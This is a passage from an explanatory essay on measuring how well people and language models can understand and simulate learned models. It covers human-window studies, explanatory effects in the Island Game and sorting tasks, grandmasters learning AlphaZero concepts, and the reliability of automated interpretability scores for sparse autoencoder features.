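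A visible formula can still help someone whose job is to look for mistakes, even though it distracted people from one strange apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed how much the formula added for each bathroom, which helped them predict a class of errors and choose their unusual apartments. They say this would have been much harder with a hidden model.

### Better tests of understanding

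Predicting a model's output may also be a poor test of whether someone understands it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that people can often guess the answers to multiple-choice questions without looking at the explanation. Such tests also tend to show people only part of a model at a time. The paper cites research by Kulesza and colleagues, who asked people to describe how a model worked and compared the number of true and false statements they made. People described the model more accurately when the explanation they received was complete and correct, even if that made the explanation much more complex.

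Ross and colleagues proposed a more active test for models that turn a few settings into a picture or a curve. People move sliders to change the settings until the output matches a target. In some models, each slider controlled one recognisable property, such as the slope of a line or the height of a wave. In others, a network had learned settings that mixed several properties.

People's performance with the sliders distinguished these two kinds of model much more reliably than their guesses at the value of one hidden setting did. Both kinds had five settings, so counting settings would not have distinguished them. The important difference was whether each setting corresponded to something people could recognise.

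### How far the results extend

All these experiments used very small models and rules. Feldman's categories had at most four features, Piltaver and colleagues' trees had at most 11 leaves, and Lage and colleagues' rule lists had at most ten lines apart from definitions. By comparison, the decision tree that played Atari Pong perfectly had 769 nodes. A language model with 7 billion weights performs about 14 billion arithmetic operations for each token, while Slack and colleagues' participants were failing at around 100 operations. The trends might continue for larger models, but people might instead stop working through the steps and look for patterns, which would make operation counts matter less.

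Readers can also use tools. Participants in Slack and colleagues' study could use an online calculator for part of the arithmetic, and someone with an AI assistant can now have it run a small model on many different inputs. This increases the number of operations a reader can manage, but the reader still has to understand any unfamiliar concepts and judge whether a prediction is sensible.

Most participants were members of the public who did the tasks online for a few dollars or less. Slack and colleagues expected their study to take 20 to 30 minutes. These conditions are fairly close to those of an applicant reading a refusal letter, but much less like those of the scientist in Doshi-Velez and Kim's example, who can spend days on one model, learn its concepts and return to confusing parts.

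## When studying a learned rule helps or harms people

In most of the experiments above, people could look at the model while they answered questions about it. A harder test is to let people study a rule, then take it away and see whether they do a task better than people who never saw the rule. An explanation can score below zero on this test, because people who only partly learn a rule may do worse than people who work the task out for themselves.

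### The human window

The idea behind such tests comes from chess endgames. By 1977, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories had computed the best move for each of the roughly 4 million positions with a king and queen against a king and rook. The side with the queen can nearly always force a win, and masters usually do so against human opponents. At a conference in Toronto, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly failed to win against Thompson's table. They wanted to know the ideas behind its defence, but nobody could tell them, because the table contained only positions and moves.

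Donald Michie concluded that a program should be both human-intelligible and human-executable, as van Emden and Vellino put it in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. A program that searches from the rules of chess is intelligible because anyone can check that it is correct, but nobody can carry out the search by hand. Thompson's table is executable because anyone could look up a move in it like a telephone number, but it gives no reason for the move. Michie's human window is the range of programs that meet both conditions.

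Programs in this range store some knowledge and leave some calculation to the user. For example, they may divide the endgame into stages, each with a goal such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. Suppose a player has five possible moves at each turn and the win is 30 turns away. To search to the end, the player would have to examine about 10²¹ lines of play. With five goals, each six turns apart, the player examines only about 78,000, but has to remember the goals and recognise which one applies. If there are too many goals, a person again can't carry out the program by hand.

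Levin's Kt also combines storage and computation, but it adds them, so a saving in one can make up for an excess in the other. Michie's window doesn't allow this, because a person has to manage both the storage and the computation.

Michie's concern was practical. In the 1970s, the Hoogovens steel company put a rolling mill under computer control and kept the operators on to supervise it. They couldn't make sense of what the computer was doing, so they were tempted to intervene when it was working well. After they learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they should have.

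### Measuring the effect of an explanation

Michie later proposed a standard called ultra-strong machine learning. A system meets it if people who study what the system has learned perform better than people who study only examples. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether a system could meet this standard. Their system learned a logic program, a set of "if–then" rules, from examples of a concept. People who read the program then classified new examples more accurately, which was the first demonstration that a system could meet the standard.

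That experiment involved simple classification and looked for a benefit. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, asked whether a learned rule could also do harm. They define the explanatory effect of a rule as

E_ex = C_ex − C.

C is a group's average accuracy on new cases after studying examples alone, and C_ex is its average accuracy after studying an explanation based on the rule that a system learned from those examples. The effect of the explanation is C_ex − C, so if accuracy is 60 percent without the explanation and 70 percent with it, the effect is 10 percentage points. A rule is beneficial if the effect is above zero and harmful if it is below zero.

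The effect depends on both the rule and the group studying it, since a rule that helps beginners may do nothing for experts. A positive effect also doesn't show that the rule is faithful to the model, because a useful tip about Go would help players even if the network it came from chose its moves in some other way.

### The two bounds of the cognitive window

Ai and colleagues tested rules for noughts and crosses. Their system learned to win as the first player, using a building block that counts "pairs". A player has a pair when two of their marks are in a line whose third square is empty.

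| Position | Rule | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Winnable in one move | Make a move that wins | 1 |
| Winnable in two | Make a move that gives you two pairs and your opponent none | 2 |
| Winnable in three | Make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after the reply you have no pair but can win in two | 7 |

They conjecture that a rule has to satisfy two bounds to be useful, and call the rules that do the cognitive window.

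One bound limits how many possible rules a learner has to search through. Suppose every clause follows one of m templates, each with a conclusion and up to j conditions, and a learner fills these in from p building blocks. If everyone in a group can take in at most n clauses, the largest space they can search has

B = mⁿ p^((1+j)n)

rules. The conjecture is that a rule from a larger space will do harm. In the experiment, m was 4, j was 2 and p was 2, which gives 32 possibilities, or 5 bits, for each clause. A limit of two clauses allows 1,024 rules, and a limit of four allows about a million. The space of seven-clause rules has about 34 billion.

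This bound limits description length, since it takes 10 bits to tell 1,024 rules apart and 35 bits to tell 34 billion apart. As long as the templates and building blocks stay the same, this is equivalent to counting clauses.

The other bound concerns the work of applying the rule. A rule should help only if applying it takes less work than carrying out a solution that uses as few building blocks as possible. The work is the number of symbols a player handles. Each variable, each mark and the final "true" or "false" count as 1. A relation counts as 1 plus the total for everything in it, so a board counts as 10, with 1 for the board itself and 1 for each square.

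Suppose X has the top left, top middle and centre squares, and O has the top right and both bottom corners. X can win by playing bottom middle. Ai and colleagues calculate that making this move has a cognitive cost of 34. Extending their method to the whole rule for winning in one move gives 57.

| Step | Symbols |
|---|---|
| Ask for a winning move from this board | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
| Ask for a legal move from this board | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
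| Find a move and the board it leads to | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 |
| Check whether the new board is won | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Answer "true" | 1 |
| Total | 57 |

The total assumes that the player tries the winning square first. Each wrong square tried before it adds about 33.

For positions winnable in one move, the learned rule is the same as the simplest solution, so the explanation saves the player no work. For positions winnable in two moves, the explanation lets the player count pairs instead of working through the opponent's replies. But the method counts only 13 symbols for checking the number of pairs, even though the player has to look along eight lines to find the pairs. It therefore understates the work needed to apply any rule that relies on such shortcuts.

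Ai and colleagues' measure is closer to the operation counts that Slack and colleagues used than to Kolmogorov complexity. Ai and colleagues call it a variant of Kolmogorov complexity, but Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program, which doesn't depend on how many steps the program takes.

### Results from the Island Game

In three early trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, explanations had no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and a group of German schoolchildren seemed overwhelmed by the information. Ai and colleagues therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations match the lines in noughts and crosses, but most people don't notice the resemblance.

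Participants first chose moves in 15 positions, five of each kind in the table of rules. They then trained on nine more positions, where they picked one of two moves and learned which was right. Half of the participants also saw an explanation in words and pictures, based on the learned rules. Finally, everyone chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the original 15 positions. The main analysis covered 58 people, 29 in each group, who were recruited online and had starting scores close to the average.

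| Position | Prediction | Result with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Winnable in one move | No benefit, because the rule saves no work | No clear difference |
| Winnable in two | Benefit possible | Better (p = 0.028) |
| Winnable in three | Harm, because the rule has too many clauses | Worse (p = 0.005) |

Here p is the chance of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect. The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. A common correction for comparing three kinds of position requires p to be below about 0.017, and only the harmful result meets that threshold. The researchers also tested students at the University of Bamberg and found no clear effect, but the analysis covered just nine students, two of whom had no explanations.

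Another 30 people from the online sample, along with 13 students, described in writing the strategy behind some of their moves. A high-quality answer had to describe every building block of the rule, unambiguously and in the right order. People who wrote such answers usually chose the right move, which supported the hypothesis that written answers reflect understanding. High-quality answers became rarer as the rules grew longer, as expected, and there were none among the 86 answers about winning in three moves.

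Ai and colleagues also expected explanations to improve the written answers, but report an improvement only for positions winnable in two moves. Among the students, 9 of 23 answers from those who had seen explanations were of high quality, compared with 1 of 9 from the others. Online, the proportions were almost the same, at 2 of 37 and 1 of 33.

### How well the bounds predicted the results

The pattern of results fits the cognitive window, but the researchers set the limit on clauses afterwards, using written answers from the same experiment. They chose two clauses for the online participants and four for the students. The rules had one, two and seven clauses, so any limit from two to six would have fitted the online results equally well. For the students, the limit of four predicted harm on positions winnable in three moves, but their scores showed no significant harm.

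The bounds also predict only failure, since a rule that satisfies both may still be useless. The improvement on positions winnable in two moves is therefore consistent with the conjecture but doesn't follow from it. For positions winnable in one move, the prediction was no effect, and with 29 people in each group, a small benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

The cause of the harm is also unclear, because the seven-clause rule both had the longest explanation and applied to the positions that required looking furthest ahead. Ai and colleagues think people learned only part of it. Someone who remembers "make exactly one pair" but forgets what should happen next could miss a better move they would otherwise have found. A stronger test would first set a limit, such as four clauses, and then teach new people three-clause and five-clause rules for equally difficult positions.

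The specific limits are unlikely to carry over to other tasks, because they depend on the templates, the building blocks and a session of about an hour. A scientist with weeks to study a model could learn much longer rules. The risk from half-learned rules may extend to other tasks. A loan officer who remembers that the lender declines applicants with low incomes, but forgets the exception for people with large savings, could make worse decisions than one who judges each application without the rule.

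### Learning to merge before learning to sort

One way to teach a long rule is to break it into parts that people can learn separately. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones. Participants ordered pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two fruits at a time. Some learned to merge two sorted rows before learning to sort, and others learned to sort first. Half of each group saw explanations of merging based on rules that a system had learned.

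The learned rule for sorting has three clauses if the learner can already merge, and five otherwise. Knowing how to merge also enlarges the vocabulary from six relations to eight, which gives more ways to fill in each clause. To compare the two cases, the researchers multiply the number of clauses by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits with merging and 5 × log₂ 6 = 12.9 bits without it. They therefore predicted that people would sort better if they learned to merge first.

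The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 who scored close to the average on a reasoning test. Those who learned merging first sorted better than those who learned sorting first (p = 0.001). But everyone took the sorting test last, so the people who learned sorting first studied merging between their sorting practice and the test. They may have forgotten more, and the researchers acknowledge that such effects are hard to rule out.

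Explanations had no significant effect on scores for either merging or sorting. Ai and colleagues had predicted no benefit for merging because the explained rule takes as much work to carry out as their simplest solution (60 symbols for merging two single numbers). But the two amounts are equal because the simplest solution is the explained rule itself. They define the simplest solution as the one with the fewest building blocks, however much work each block takes, and the system's building blocks already included comparing two numbers and adding the smaller one to the list. With more basic building blocks, the same explanation might have counted as a shortcut.

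The explanations may have changed how people sorted. Among those who learned merging first and saw explanations, the number who used something like quick sort rose from 7 of 20 in training to 13 in the test. Quick sort divides items into those lighter and heavier than a chosen one. Without explanations, the number who used something like merge sort rose from 2 of 20 to 9. This is surprising, since the explanations were about merging. The researchers compared people's choices with 24 versions of sorting algorithms and reported the clearest change in each group, so another experiment would need to confirm these shifts.

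### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Noughts and crosses and sorting have known solutions that fit on a page. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people something that no one had written down. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from worse ones it had considered, and treated each pattern as a concept.

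The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't know the concept could learn it from examples. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. Another filter removed the concepts that AlphaZero's games accounted for no better than human games did, which were 27.1 percent of the rest. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

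| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness allowed a queen sacrifice later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

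Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since with this mix of gains and losses it should be at least about 0.3. If gains and losses had been equally likely, there would have been about a 5 percent chance of eight or more gains among the ten scores that changed.

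The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept.

The grandmasters saw no written rules or names for the concepts, so there were no clauses to count and the experiment doesn't test the cognitive window. The researchers say that it is hard to label the concepts without oversimplifying them. But the experiment does measure simulatability, since the players had to predict AlphaZero's moves in new positions. A few example lines may have been enough because the players already knew so much chess, and this knowledge is the z in the conditional complexity K(f | z). The same lines would probably teach a beginner nothing.

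Other chess networks may also represent the game in ways that differ from human concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be identified from its early layers with up to 85 percent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 percent. Schut and colleagues took their concepts from late layers of AlphaZero. If the grandmasters' gains are real, experts can learn some of what a network represents in its late layers, even if they have no word for it.

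## Automated interpretability scores compared with human judgement

The dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can contain tens of thousands of features, and each needs a description. Experiments with people are too slow to test them all, so researchers use language models both to write the descriptions and to test them.

One language model reads texts in which a feature is active and writes a short label, such as "words describing round or circular shapes". A second model reads the label, but not those texts, and predicts where the feature will be active in new ones. The accuracy of its predictions is the feature's automated interpretability score. This is a version of forward simulation in which a model, instead of a person, predicts the activity of one feature rather than the whole model's output.

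### From neurons to dictionaries

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method for the neurons of GPT-2. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, they ran the network on 50,000 texts and used the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly to label it. GPT-4 wrote the label, then used it to predict the neuron's activity on every token of other texts. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. Most neurons are rarely active, so random texts contain little activity to predict. The researchers therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random and strongly activating texts.

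OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, according to OpenAI's summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Most scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. OpenAI suggested that some neurons' behaviour may be "impossible to describe succinctly". Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found that even the most confident labels had high error rates, and that the labelled neurons had little or no causal effect on how the network handled the concepts in their labels.

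*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, includes a simpler version as one of its eight measures. For each feature, the judge, GPT-4o mini, is given 14 texts and predicts which ones activate the feature. Ten of the texts are random, two are those that activate the feature most strongly, and two are sampled so that texts with stronger activation are more likely to be chosen. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 features.

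A judge that always answered "none" would score about 71 percent if the features were inactive on the random texts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured an average of 83.9 percent for a widely used SAE, which is less than halfway from 71 percent to a perfect score.

### Agreement between machine and human judges

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the detection and fuzzing tests. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether marked tokens fit the label. Karvonen and colleagues adapted their yes-or-no test from detection. They report that the earlier study found a correlation between language models' judgements and people's.

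In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three people repeat the machine's task for 30 features. For each feature, they saw the same activating texts as the machine, wrote their own label, and then predicted which of 15 new texts would activate the feature.

| Annotator | Answers that matched GPT-5-mini's | Correlation between feature scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 96.7% | 0.63 |
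| 3 | 97.6% | 0.86 |
| Average | 97.3% | 0.74 |

Each annotator differed from the machine on only 10 to 15 of 450 answers. Guessing could not produce such close agreement, although many of the texts were easy to rule out. The correlations are lower because most features had high scores, so the scores varied little. One different answer changes a feature's score by almost 7 percentage points, enough to move it far up or down the ranking. With 30 features, an observed correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.87.

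*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a different kind of score with human judgement. Its system describes what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are related. A language model then rates the account of this relation from 1 to 5. Two researchers experienced with SAEs rated 40 of these accounts for plausibility without seeing the automated ratings, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the automated ones. The automated ratings matched one researcher's on whether an account deserved at least a 4 in 38 cases, and the other's in 37. The two researchers agreed with each other in 37.

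These studies support using a language model in place of a person for the tasks they tested. Jin and colleagues asked people to recognise texts that activate a feature, and Liu and colleagues asked whether an account was plausible. Neither study asked anyone to predict what the model being explained would write, so neither measured that model's simulatability.

### What a good label leaves out

A label could earn a perfect automated score by describing what activates a feature, without mentioning the feature's effect on the model's output. Liu and colleagues describe a feature that responds to tourism and makes the model more likely to name destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Another responds to the word "progress" but promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". Of 215 features with well-supported descriptions of both activation and effect, 70.7 percent promoted something different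 in meaning from what activated them. That percentage is rough, because the two human raters chose the same category for the relation between activation and effect for only 70 percent of the features they checked.

An explanation can score highly even if the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on networks with random weights. In many settings, the automated scores were similar to those for trained networks. A likely reason is that even a random network responds differently to different words, so an SAE can find features that are active on particular words and easy to label. These labels may be accurate, but they describe patterns in the text rather than anything the network learned to compute. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing scores with those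 from randomised networks.

If labels capture what features do, SAEs with higher scores should also be more useful for steering, which means amplifying a feature to push a model's output towards a concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), using 90 SAEs on three language models. Another language model judged whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

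Kendall's rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, so the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in roughly 65 percent of pairs. The relation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs. When Wang and colleagues selected the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next token, steering improved greatly but its relation to interpretability disappeared. A possible explanation is that labels describe what activates a feature, while steering depends on how the feature affects the model's output. Steering is only one use of an explanation, and a feature that is useless for steering may still help someone understand the model.

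### Stable averages and unstable features

Chanin checked six of SAEBench's measures for random noise, agreement with known answers, and the ability to tell SAEs apart. Two of them, which test whether switching off a few features removes a concept, failed badly. In some settings, their scores fell as an SAE received more training.

The automated interpretability score was less noisy. Over five repetitions with the same SAE, its standard deviation was 0.4 percentage points, so a difference of about 1.6 points between two single runs is probably real. Chanin couldn't check the score against known answers, because the true features in the artificial data used for that test had no meaning that anyone could put into words. The score also didn't reliably distinguish four variants of one SAE design, because differences between training runs and between stages of training obscured any differences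 between the variants.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, seem at first to contradict the finding of low noise. They changed the texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices affected scores more than the design of the SAE did. For token-by-token prediction on one small model, the random draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variation, and the design for less than 7 percent.

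The difference is that Chanin measured the average over many features, while van der Ben and colleagues followed individual ones. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within).

Here σ²_between is the variance between features, and σ²_within is the variance in one feature's score when the conditions change. A value of at least 0.75 counts as good. Across random draws, the value for detection was only 0.18 on one model and 0.07 on the other. The top ten features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as they would by chance.

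Averaging over 1,000 features cancels most of this noise, so the score can be adequate for comparing very different SAEs but poor for deciding whether to trust a particular feature. An auditor checking whether one feature of the lender's network represented postcodes would need many more test examples than SAEBench uses.

### Answering without reading the label

The way researchers build the test can also give away the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked at fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features. Most examples of an active feature were 17-token extracts with the strongest activity on the ninth token. The ninth token was usually marked in these examples but almost never in those where the feature was inactive.

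Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked was right 97.9 percent of the time, averaged over active and inactive examples. The language models given the labels scored 83.8 percent. The website doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software, partly by guessing its version. But a rule that only counts the marks, which doesn't depend on that guess, scored 96.9 percent.

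The original neuron tests have a similar weakness because their files list the most strongly activating texts first. Across 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five texts had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activity, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels.

In the few fuzzing examples where the position of the mark pointed to the wrong answer, the language models rarely followed it, so they may not have relied on this shortcut. Chen also didn't show that the flaw changed the ranking of features. The labels did contain information, since on ordinary text cut at random points, one judge reached a correlation of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features. SAEBench's test doesn't mark tokens, so it doesn't allow this shortcut. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score possible without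 reading the label, and the "none" rule gives one such baseline for SAEBench.

### Starting from concepts that people chose

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use human annotations instead of machine-written labels. They take images in which people have already marked attributes, such as a bird's striped belly, and look for the features whose activity best matches each attribute. They then test these features on pairs of images that differ in one attribute. If the belly changes from plain to striped, the features matched to "striped belly" should switch on.

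Of all the measures Klotz and colleagues evaluated, only these two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from SAEs with random weights. Heap and colleagues ran a different check, in which they trained the SAE on a randomised network. Recognising an untrained SAE is a basic requirement, because a measure that can't do this can't show that training found anything. But Klotz and colleagues designed the two successful measures themselves and tested only image models. Their approach also covers only concepts that someone has annotated, so it would miss unfamiliar ideas like those in AlphaZero.

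Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but their features often responded less well when an attribute changed. The researchers recommend dictionaries of moderate size. In SAEBench, by contrast, the automated score generally rose as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000.

### Ratings compared with forecasts

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations that people rate highly help them predict a model's outputs. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models were neural networks that judged whether film reviews were positive and whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

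Participants predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, so the researchers could measure what the explanations added. In one version, participants studied 16 explained examples and then predicted the output on new inputs. In the other, they saw an explanation for one input and predicted what the model would do with an altered copy of that input. The model was right on half of the original inputs and wrong on the other half, so participants couldn't succeed just by working out the correct answer.

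The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a short weighted list of features, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points. Explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised accuracy on altered inputs by nearly 10 percentage points. No other improvement was statistically clear. The researchers made 20 overlapping comparisons, so they could expect about one result this clear by chance alone.

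Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in how accurately participants predicted the model's output on altered inputs. On the income data, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Hase and Bansal therefore found no evidence that ratings predict how well people can forecast the model, but they stress that they haven't ruled out a link. A combination of four kinds of explanation received some of the highest ratings without clearly improving predictions.

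This matters when researchers validate machine judges against human ratings. The judge in Liu and colleagues' study agreed with experts about which accounts were plausible. But if plausibility is a poor guide to whether an account helps people, a machine that reproduces expert opinion is an equally poor guide. Neither this study nor the one by Jin and colleagues repeats the 2020 experiment with language models, because their participants never had to predict a language model's output. A repeat would give people the labels of the features active on a prompt, ask them to predict the model's answer to an altered prompt, and compare their results with those of people who had no labels.

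### Whether the scores measure simplicity

The automated score measures accuracy. Jin and colleagues tell the machine to keep labels "as short and simple as possible" and set a limit of 30 words, but length doesn't affect the score. A three-word label and a 30-word label that lead to the same predictions get the same score.

The number of labels doesn't affect the score either, although many short labels together make a long explanation, as they do for neurons. At 30 words each, the labels for 4,000 features would take over eight hours to read, and those for 65,000 nearly six days. The larger dictionary would probably score higher, since narrower features are often easier to label accurately. Karvonen and colleagues explored a test based on minimum description length (MDL), which could have accounted for dictionary size, but it isn't among the eight measures in SAEBench.

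The score can also miss exceptions that a complete description would need. SAEs often suffer from absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one. A feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because another feature activates on that word instead. The accurate label is then "starts with S, except for 'short' and some other words", but a small test is unlikely to include the exceptions. Jin and colleagues trained several SAE designs five times each, with very different amounts of absorption.

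| SAE design | Automated score | Absorption (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.931 | 0.191 |
| OrtSAE | 0.930 | 0.082 |
| C²R | 0.931 | 0.066 |
| Matryoshka | 0.931 | 0.036 |

The automated scores are practically identical, although the features of the first design need many more exceptions to describe accurately.

Other metrics come closer to measuring an explanation's size. SAEBench's splitting test counts how many features an SAE uses for a single concept, such as words that start with a certain letter. Klotz and colleagues match an attribute to a group of features, and add features to the group only while the match improves. But their final score depends only on how well the group matches, so one feature and a group of ten score the same if they match equally well.

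Adding the label's length to the score, as MDL would, might change little. Suppose a feature is active in 1 percent of a million texts. Listing those texts takes about 81,000 bits, while a 30-word label takes about 960 bits at 32 bits a word, the rate used in the earlier estimate of reading speed. Under MDL, extending a label from five words to 30 would be worthwhile if it shortened the list by just 1 percent. As with the lender's thirty-line rule, a longer explanation barely affects the score when there is enough data, but the reader still has to read it.

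An error-length curve would keep a label's accuracy separate from its length. Researchers could limit labels to 5, 10 and 30 words and report the accuracy at each length, using the same test texts and the same judge. That would measure how simply someone can describe when a single feature is active. To measure how simply someone can explain the model, they would have to limit the total length of all the labels a reader receives and test how well the reader predicts the model's output.
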